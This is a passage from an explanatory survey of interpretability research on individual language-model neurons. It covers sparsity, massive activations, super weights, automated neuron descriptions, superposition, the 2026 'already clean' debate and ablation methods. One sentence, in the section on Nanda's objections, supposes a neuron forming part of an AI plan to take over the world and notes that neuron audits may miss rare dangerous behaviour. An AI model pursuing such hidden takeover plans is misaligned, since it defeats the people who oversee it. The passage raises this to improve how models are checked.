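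They then compared the detectors' output weights with the vocabulary. The weights often favored plausible next words, as Geva and colleagues would have predicted, but more than 80% of the detectors also suppressed the tokens that activated them. The residual stream at a position starts as a vector for the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so removing the current token helps. If this interpretation is right, a neuron that is high whenever the text reaches "orange" usually makes "orange" less likely to come next. However, these neurons are in early layers, where translating output weights into words is least reliable.

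Other neurons turn on or off depending on a token's position. Voita and colleagues calculated how much information a token's position, from 1 to 2,048, gave about whether each neuron was on. Some neurons were on throughout certain ranges of positions and off everywhere else, whether the text was an encyclopedia article, mathematics or code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off in a repeating pattern, each shifted relative to the others, so that together they covered every position. The larger models had no such repeating patterns and encoded position less exactly.

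A position neuron can be at its highest value because the text has reached its 300th token, whatever that token is. Such neurons do not fit the idea that each neuron matches a kind of text and promotes the words that follow it. Their output weights also do not seem to favor any meaningful set of words. Position neurons are not limited to ReLU models, since Gurnee and colleagues later found them in GPT-2.

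### How many neurons are on at once

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of neurons that are on for a given token. Its main language model was T5-Base, a ReLU model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Before training, about half of the model's neurons were on, as expected with random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so about 83 per layer are on for a typical token. Deeper and wider models had lower percentages, although widening a model still raised the number of neurons that were on.

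Li and colleagues checked 409,600 positions in T5 to see whether the low average came from a few neurons that were always on while the rest never were. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were on less than a tenth of the time, and a few were on about half the time. None was dead, and the least active neuron was on about 0.001% of the time, or at roughly four positions. The other layers looked similar. ReLU therefore does not always lead to dead neurons. T5 had none even in a sample about fifty times smaller than the one in which many of OPT's neurons never turned on.

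A neuron that is rarely on may not represent anything specific. In one experiment, they trained an image-recognition transformer on pictures with random labels, which left no real categories to learn, and still fewer than 10% of the neurons in any layer were on. They suspect that the training process itself drives activations down, whatever the data.

Some recent models still have activations that are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of ReLU, and found that 92.7% of its activations were zero. The share hardly changed between batches of text; the lowest share in 256 batches was 91.8%.

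### Models without exact zeros

Most current models use gated neurons, whose activations are almost never exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) studied the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. Many activations in these models are close to zero, but the activation functions give no natural cutoff for calling a neuron inactive, so the share of inactive neurons depends on the cutoff chosen.

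Szatkowski and colleagues ranked a layer's activations by size and kept the largest until they made up a chosen fraction of the total. Suppose five neurons have activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and −0.4, whose sizes add up to 10. The first three make up 90% of the total, so at that fraction the other two, or 40% of the neurons, count as inactive. At 80%, only the first two are kept, and 60% count as inactive. They chose the fraction by setting the remaining activations to zero and checking that the model kept 99% of its accuracy. The share of inactive neurons tended to rise with model size but varied between tasks. It measures how many activations can be removed with little loss of accuracy, so it is not directly comparable to T5's 2.7%.

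ReLU neurons never have negative activations. A plain GELU or SiLU neuron may be negative on most tokens, but only slightly. For a gated neuron, the share of negative activations depends partly on an arbitrary choice of sign, because of the sign symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze noted. A neuron that is negative on 90% of tokens in one version of the parameters is positive on 90% of them in an equivalent version, so readers need its output weights to interpret a histogram of its activations.

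Some neurons usually have a value other than zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots the values of neurons inside attention heads, which pass through no activation function. Most neurons had values spread evenly around zero, but a minority had values clustered elsewhere, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. The paper does not cover MLP neurons. But if an MLP neuron were usually at 3, a value of 0 would be unusual, and sorting its activations by size would miss it.

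### Values that are huge on almost every text

The largest values inside a language model often change the least from text to text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the term "massive activation" for a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. They measured the residual stream after each layer, so these values are coordinates of the residual stream vector, not neuron activations.

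In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 residual-stream values after each layer, and at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive values always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared only at the first token. They emerged abruptly after an early layer, stayed almost constant through the middle of the model and shrank in the last few layers.

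Across 100 long texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, less than 6% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. A coordinate of median size in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it varied far more relative to its size.

Almost any token can produce massive activations when it comes first in a text, whatever its meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. More than 98% of the tokens produced massive activations in every model. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way on every text and moves its vector toward the direction that triggers the large values.

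### How one neuron can produce them

Neurons usually create massive activations, although these are not themselves neuron activations. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced them to individual output weights of neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, the weight they identified connects neuron 7890 in the second layer to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates that Sun, Chen and colleagues had found. The neuron's activation is already large, and multiplying it by this unusually large weight gives the massive value.

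Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. When they set the single super weight of the original Llama 7B to zero, its average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by only about one point. When they removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so losing that activation caused only part of the damage.

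Gated neurons are well suited to producing extreme values. Suppose one coordinate of a neuron's normalized input, x, is much larger than the rest. If the neuron's gate weight and plain weight for that coordinate are g and p, its gate pre-activation is close to g × x and its plain sum is close to p × x. When g × x is large and positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, so

activation ≈ g × p × x²

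and doubling x makes the activation about four times as large. When g × x is large and negative, the gate closes and the activation is close to zero.

Mao, Chen and colleagues found this mechanism in six models (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026). In Llama 3.2 1B, the critical input is coordinate 894 in the second layer. For the first token of one random sequence, it was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between about −0.8 and 1.0. As the coordinate grows, the layer's output comes almost entirely from neuron 1417, one of 8,192. Mao and colleagues also ran the MLP on random vectors. The output contained massive values when they put the largest number in coordinate 894, but not when they put it in either of two other coordinates.

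Neuron 1417 would come near the top of almost any ranking of that layer's activations at the first position, whatever the text was about.

### Setting the values to zero and to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their average over other texts had almost no effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, with the LLaMA2-13B figures from the original study and the others from Owen and colleagues.

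| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

A massive activation on a particular text is its average across texts plus a small deviation that depends on the text. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its average removes only the deviation. The LLaMA2-13B results therefore show that the model depends on the average and makes almost no use of the deviation.

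But only the deviation differs between texts. The constant is the same whether the managers like one athlete or several, so it cannot be why the verb changes from "does" to "do". Like the bias b in a plain neuron, it affects every result but carries no information about the input.

Ablating a weight and testing a single text can make the weight seem responsible for a particular word when its role is more general. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama 7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. After Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Over 500 other prompts, the same removal made "the" about twice as likely, the period five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely. The model needs the weight to predict meaningful words in general, which does not explain why it chose "cold" over "long" or "over".

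Massive activations act mainly through attention. Later positions attend heavily to the tokens that contain these values, and what they copy from those tokens is nearly the same on every text. This fits the earlier observation that attention heads attend to the first token when attending elsewhere would not be useful. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or a few late layers add values of about the same size and opposite sign, so the massive activations contribute little directly to the logits.

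Trained models can depend on massive activations even though good prediction does not require them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. In the standard design, the largest activation reached 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Normalizing the output of each attention and MLP step, as well as its input, cut the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, to 9.8.

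### Similar recordings, different effects

A recording shows how often a neuron is on, the range of its values and which tokens trigger it. Except where a value is exactly zero, the recording cannot show how the prediction would have differed if the value had been different. To find that out, one has to change the value or calculate the effect of changing it.

Work on super weights also shows that size is an unreliable substitute. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B, a small open model, and found that the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on every text. Setting the weights listed by Yu and colleagues to zero increased that model's perplexity more than 3,600-fold, and four other models also collapsed. In five further models, Subramanian and colleagues removed weights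 chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but they may have removed the wrong weights because they did not look for activation spikes in those five models.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable sign in the recordings that distinguishes harmful removals from harmless ones. Models whose massive activations rose sharply, stayed level and then fell sharply tended to be damaged more, but Gemma 7B did not follow that pattern and still collapsed. Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-4 both have values that meet the definition of a massive activation, but setting those values to zero destroys one model and barely affects the other, a difference discovered only by intervening.

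## Describing a neuron by the texts that activate it most

Reading the texts that produce a neuron's highest activations makes its recorded values easier to interpret. If the twenty highest activations all fall on the names of cheeses, it seems natural to call it a cheese neuron and to assume that the model is predicting something about cheese whenever the neuron's activation is high. Many claims about what individual neurons mean rest on this kind of evidence.

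Researchers run the model over a large collection of texts, record the neuron's activation at every position, and keep the excerpts with the highest values. A person or another language model reads those excerpts, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a short description of what they share. To test the description, researchers use it to predict the neuron's activations on excerpts that the describer has not seen, then compare the predictions with the real values.

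Without the last step, a description only summarizes a list, and people easily find themes in lists. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had graduate students look for themes in neurons' top tokens, and the students also found some in random vectors.

### Automatic descriptions and their scores

Reading excerpts by hand takes too long when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 first wrote a description of each neuron from the excerpts that activated it most. Then, given only that description and a new excerpt, it predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

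Suppose a neuron has the activations below on a short sentence, and someone proposes two descriptions of it, "names of fruit" and "nature".

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "names of fruit" | Predicted from "nature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ripe | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| pear | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 10 |

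The description "names of fruit" scores 0.91, and "nature" scores 0.22. "Names of fruit" scores high because of a single token, even though it misses the smaller activations at "ate" and "ripe". A description can therefore score well while missing most of a neuron's mild activations.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received a description with a score of at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Researchers often cite a lower threshold, a score of about 0.7, above which a description accounts for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations (this share is the square of the correlation). According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, passed this threshold. Bills and colleagues normally scored each description on a mixture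 of top-activating and random excerpts. When they used random excerpts alone, only 732 neurons passed.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. OpenAI had evidence for the second possibility. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, and rose again when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after it was given the neuron's activations on them. Human descriptions were still better than GPT-4's. But OpenAI also acknowledged that some neurons might respond to many distinct concepts, or to a single concept for which people have no word. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on both GPT-2 XL's neurons and GPT-4's ability to describe them, and nobody could tell at the time how much each contributed to the low scores.

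### A description for each side

OpenAI's procedure treated negative activations as zero. This loses little information in GPT-2 XL, whose ungated neurons never go far below zero. But a gated neuron can have strongly negative activations, and the texts that produce them can be quite different from those that make it positive. Researchers therefore describe the positive and negative sides of the neuron's range, called its poles, separately.

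In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B this way. The model has 458,752 neurons, and each needs a description for each of its two poles, which makes more than 900,000 in total. For each pole, one language model proposed a varied pool of descriptions, and a second, which they had trained to approximate human judgment, picked the best. They then trained a smaller model to write descriptions of similar quality directly, which made it practical to cover the whole network.

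Describing the top texts for positive and negative activations separately also helps explain how a neuron affects the next-word prediction, because its direct effects in the two cases are opposite.

*NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's high-activation texts into groups that seem to share a concept and writes a description for each group.

### The same neuron on different collections of text

The top excerpts are a tiny sample of the cases in which a neuron is active. If a neuron is on at 1% of positions in a collection of ten million tokens, it is on 100,000 times, and the top twenty excerpts show one in five thousand of those cases. The top twenty also depend on the collection. A neuron might reach 9 on legal contracts, 7 on recipes and 5 on football reports. In a collection of web pages without contracts, every top excerpt would be a recipe, and "recipes" would seem to describe the neuron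 very well.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They took the sentences that most activated a given unit from Wikipedia articles, books, Quora questions and a set of question-answering passages. A unit's top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but those from another often had a different theme that was just as obvious. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt a description based on its theme.

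"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to two causes. Each text collection covers only a narrow slice of English, and BERT places similar sentences near one another in its vector space, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. The illusion also appeared for combinations of several units. The units were coordinates of BERT's output vectors, which correspond more to the residual stream than to MLP neurons, so the effect may differ in size for MLP neurons. But the reasoning applies to anything that researchers describe by its top texts. One remedy that takes little extra work is to describe the neuron from one collection and test the description on another.

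### Whether a good description names a cause

A description based on the texts that activate a neuron most tells readers about the neuron's inputs. It can be correct and still mislead them about the neuron's effect on the next word. For example, "text where a year comes next" would be a good description of some of Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons, but these neurons make years less likely.

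Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They chose descriptions that had scored well, to give the method its best chance. In the first test, they took each description literally, as a claim that the neuron is active on texts about a certain concept and on no others. They wrote new texts, some of which mentioned the concept, and checked the activations. Neurons were often inactive on texts that matched their descriptions, and often active on texts that did not.

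In the second test, they treated each description as a causal claim. If a neuron represents the concept of a year, then replacing its activation with the one from a text with a different year should move the output toward that year. They compared this with replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons. Most of the described neurons did no better than the random ones.

A description can fail this second test and still be correct. A neuron may respond to years quite reliably, but if dozens of others do too, changing it alone would alter very little. Readers of such descriptions usually infer from "this neuron is high on texts about years" that "this neuron is why the model predicted a year", and the result rules out that inference. For the best-scored descriptions available in 2023, it was usually no more reliable than picking neurons at random.

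### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

For many neurons, no single description seemed to fit. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Neurons in language models also seemed hard to describe. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

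The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that hold five concepts. One way to fit five concepts is to give each a direction in the plane of the two neurons' activations, 72 degrees from the next.

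| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| ship | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer can detect which concept is present by taking the dot product of the two activations with each concept's direction. If the text is about a dog, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its neighbors "apple" and "rain", and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.5 correctly picks out "dog". But if the text is about a dog and a heart, the two vectors add up to (0.19, 0.59). The result is then 0.19 for both "dog" and "heart" and 0.62 for "apple", so the same threshold picks out only "apple", which is not in the text. The arrangement is useful only for concepts that rarely occur together, so the hypothesis predicts that networks will use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

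In a list of the top texts for neuron 2, texts about apples would come first, followed by texts about hearts. The two concepts are unrelated and share a neuron only because of where their directions happened to fall. If most neurons were like this, describing them one at a time would be hopeless. That conclusion led many researchers to sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the separate concepts.

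Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. In the simplest, the concepts' directions do not line up with the neurons. Suppose there are just two concepts, at (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Two neurons can represent both without interference, but neuron 1 responds equally to each.

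### The claim that most neurons have one main job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron-description project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. The informal essay, labelled a "working hypothesis", comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people can understand models, which is a reason to look closely at the essay's counting method.

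Cammarata based his estimates on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He puts the share of poles with a single main job at about 90%, and many of these also have minor side jobs close to the main one. About 7% combine two jobs that are related to each other, and he cannot yet explain some 2% to 4%. For GPT-2 XL, the model in which OpenAI had found so few describable neurons, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an estimate of about 70% of a random sample of 500.

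| Model | Units counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description accounts for over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures describe the same network, so the improvement between 2023 and 2026 came from better tools and an easier standard, not from changes in the neurons. A sample of 500 puts the 70% within about four percentage points of the true share, so sampling error is a minor concern compared with deciding what counts as one meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

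Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron with one role at its positive pole and an unrelated role at its negative pole counts as two poles with a single role each. If 90% of poles have one main role and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one main role at each pole, and many of those neurons still have two roles in all. Counting poles is reasonable in a gated model, but it is more lenient than the older test of whether a neuron has a single meaning.

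Cammarata acknowledges much of this. The percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations, the neuron's depth in the network and what counts as one thing. Weak activations matter most. One neuron responds to the Titanic at its highest values, but at lower values it also responds to stories of other voyages, to steam engines and to other technology of the period. Someone who read only the top excerpts would call it a Titanic neuron and miss this wider range. For sets of neurons he examined more closely, again at strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, though he calls these samples relatively small.

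Cammarata thinks why several things share a neuron matters more than how many do. If superposition is the reason, the things should be unrelated and rarely occur together. He proposes recursive generalization instead, in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes, during training, to respond to something close to it, and then to something close to that. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its top texts at the end of training might look unrelated, but someone who had followed the neuron through training would see the link.

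Other apparent mixtures came from poor tools. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that was active mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often active when the next word was "boat". His tool had missed this pattern because it used only the text before each activation, and a description made that way can miss what a neuron helps the model predict.

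### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata's most striking example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he helped make famous in *Zoom In*, a 2020 article with Chris Olah. He went back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what single feature they might share. His answer was a V shape, which fits both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle.

Any list of images has something in common if one looks hard enough, so a proposed common feature is worth little until it predicts something new. Earlier writers thought that the search for a feature shared by cats and cars had already failed this test. *what are polysemantic neurons* considers whether a neuron active for both responds to "sleekness", and reports that researchers looked for other sleek things that activated it and found only cats and cars. V-shapes are a better explanation because they also fit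 images that would be hard to guess from "cats and cars", such as flames and pool tables. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron is active for V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and Hindustan Times adds pool tables to the list but not the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. Round shapes lower the neuron's activation.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron responds only to V shapes. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally pointed flame does, the V shape explains why both activate it, but not why the cat's face activates it more.

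Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. Superposition would predict that the smaller versions combine unrelated things instead. This is better evidence against superposition than any single reinterpretation of a neuron, because he changed the network and observed the result, but it comes from image networks.

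An older study by Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other copies that was consistently active on the same texts. This result is hard to square with the idea that a neuron's grouping follows from the structure of the data. It does not refute Cammarata, since two networks could group the same texts in different but sensible ways, but it does mean that chance strongly affects which texts a given neuron responds to.

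### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, a coauthor of the 2021 framework for transformers, leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His first complaint is that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning. Several of its own examples still look polysemantic to him.

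Cammarata can count the "do it yourself" neuron as one neuron with one main function and an offshoot, because he knows how the offshoot arose. But someone using the neuron cannot tell from that history whether a high activation means the text contains the letters "iy" or a phrase about home repairs. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata as saying that we should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Nanda could accept every fact in that statement and still call the neuron polysemantic. This part of the dispute is about terminology, but the 90% figure depends on which terms one uses.

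Nanda raises a further objection that would hold even if everyone agreed on the definition. He worries, Hindustan Times reports, that one may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee of having the complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with another that represents socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the same problem applies to ordinary neurons because later layers respond to combinations. The role of an activation can depend on which other neurons are high at the same moment, and a collection of top texts for one neuron would show nothing unusual. Such a collection is therefore likely to miss the cases that matter to someone checking a model for rare, dangerous behavior.

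According to HeadTopics, Nanda also argues that understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons connect into circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. Cammarata's view is closer to this than the headlines suggested. He wants researchers to study neurons together with their circuits, and thinks that each neuron they understand makes its neighbors easier to understand. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he says he has stopped thinking of neurons as nouns and thinks of them "more as control flow", with the emphasis on what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. The two disagree about how much researchers can learn by starting from single neurons. Nanda thinks that good labels for most neurons would still leave most of the work of understanding a model undone. The October audit doesn't test this, since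 it counted labels.

### What Goodfire's technical paper added

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper promised in the essay, came out on 10 November. It studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't directly test the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B. Its changed method does address some of the older objections. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each high activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the activations by these connections instead of sorting the neuron's top texts by topic. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same group, or mode, if the neuron plays the same part in both.

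By this measure, most neurons have either a single mode or one whose causal effect is much larger than that of the others. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more careful claim than the essay's title.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested those descriptions. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy to pass with a description that is too broad. If a neuron responded only to cheese, the description "food" would still separate most passages about cheese from random ones. Passages about bread or butter would be a harder test. The judge model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything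 in a collection of ten billion tokens. This bears on the interpretability illusion because the descriptions worked outside the collection they came from. It shows that a description includes something that raises the neuron's activation, but it may leave out other things that do.

The test most relevant to prediction replaced a neuron's real activations with ones a model had guessed from its description. Removing a neuron makes the language model's predictions worse, and putting in the guessed activations undid 73% of the damage that this method could undo. Huang and colleagues had found almost no causal value in the best descriptions of 2023, so this is progress, though the two tests differ. The 73% applies to high activations. Weaker ones are harder to describe, and how much they matter to the prediction is a separate question.

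Part of the apparent tidiness may come from the kind of model Goodfire chose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others unused. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that neurons in such experts look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering procedure sorted the tokens instead of the router. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from how the texts were sorted, which is a new version of the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. On 28 November, it was still preparing a labeling study to test the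 90% figure.

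## Changing a neuron's value and watching the prediction

Researchers overwrite a neuron's activation while the model is running to learn how it affects the prediction. The model's computation is repeatable, so any change in the prediction must come from the overwritten value. The meaning of the change is less certain because it depends on the replacement value.

### Four replacement values

Ablation usually sets the neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many texts. A swap, like the one used to find the " an" neuron, replaces the activation with the neuron's value on another text, usually one that differs from the first in one way. Clamping holds the activation at a chosen value, often far above its normal range, whatever the text.

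Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.2 at the end of "The athlete that the managers like", 2.8 when "athlete" becomes "athletes", and 3.0 on average over ordinary text. Each unit of activation adds 2 to the lead of "does" over "do". On the singular text, "does" leads by 3 when the neuron's value is left unchanged. The last column ignores all words except "does" and "do".

| Replacement | New activation | Lead of "does" | Probability of "does" |
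|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Zero | 0 | −3.4 | 3% |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 | 93% |
| Value on the plural text | 2.8 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Clamped at 10 | 10 | 16.6 | Almost 100% |

This neuron adds 6.4 to the lead of "does" after "athlete" and 5.6 after "athletes", where the correct verb is "do". Only 0.8 of its contribution depends on the noun, and the swap removes only that part. As with massive activations, setting the neuron to zero mostly measures the effect of removing a constant, so the second row alone makes this neuron look like the reason the model picks "does".

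Later layers make the problem worse because training adjusted them to inputs in which this neuron is near 3. Their response to a value of 0 may have little to do with verbs.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. They take a neuron's activations on two contrasting texts, find the midpoint, and calculate

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (value on the other text − value on this text)

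On this scale, the neuron's actual value is a dose of +1, the midpoint is 0 and a full swap is −1. In the example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −15, far outside the range that separates a singular noun from a plural one. Setting it to its average is a dose of 0 only because the average happens to equal the midpoint. If the two texts gave activations of 3.2 and 3.1, the same average would be a dose of −3. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, neurons specialized for a task rarely rested at zero, and replacing an activation with the average sometimes gave a dose as large as 5.1.

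Pochinkov and colleagues expect ablation to do damage in two ways, by removing the information in the neuron's value and by adding noise if the new value is unusual. They tested several replacement values on a random half of the neurons inside Mistral 7B's attention heads. The intact model's top prediction was the correct next token 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when they set each neuron to its most common value, 50% with its average and 48% with zero. These results are close because most of these neurons have values centered on zero. MLP neurons could behave differently.

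Values taken from unrelated inputs reduced accuracy far more, to 27% when they came from random characters and 18% when they came from text that another model had generated. Each neuron does produce such values on some input, but together the values give later layers information about the wrong text. A swap is therefore easiest to interpret when the two texts are nearly identical.

A swap can also reveal a neuron that ablation misses. In the earlier example with "apple", "pear" and "stone", neuron C's activation was near zero on the first text, so removing C barely changed the probability of "apple". Setting C to 2.86, its activation on the second text, raises the probability of "stone" to about 99% and lowers that of "apple" to below 1%. The prediction on the first text therefore depends on C's activation being near zero.

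### Needed and sufficient neurons

Removing a neuron tests whether a prediction depends on it, while raising its value tests whether it can cause the prediction. A neuron can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the lead of " an" over " a", and the rest of the model puts " a" ahead by 2. With both neurons active, " an" leads by 4. Removing either one leaves " an" ahead by 1, so either neuron alone is enough for the prediction. Now suppose the two neurons contribute the same amounts as before, but the rest of the model puts " a" ahead by 5. With both neurons active, " an" leads by 1. Removing either one puts " a" ahead, so the prediction now depends on both.

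The swap showed that the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large can raise the probability of " an", but the model might still predict " an" on the apple text without that neuron.

Clamping a neuron, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value, can change the model's prediction sharply. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that specialize in one word. Davies multiplied each neuron's up-projection weights by the unembedding and ranked tokens by the result, which selects neurons by what they detect rather than what they add to the residual stream. For neuron 1,442 in layer 26, the top tokens included "dog", "puppy" and words for dogs in other languages. Davies then gave the model the prompt "My favourite animal is" and clamped the neuron at values from −500 to 500. The probability of "dog" fell to zero at strongly negative values and exceeded 90% at strongly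 positive ones.

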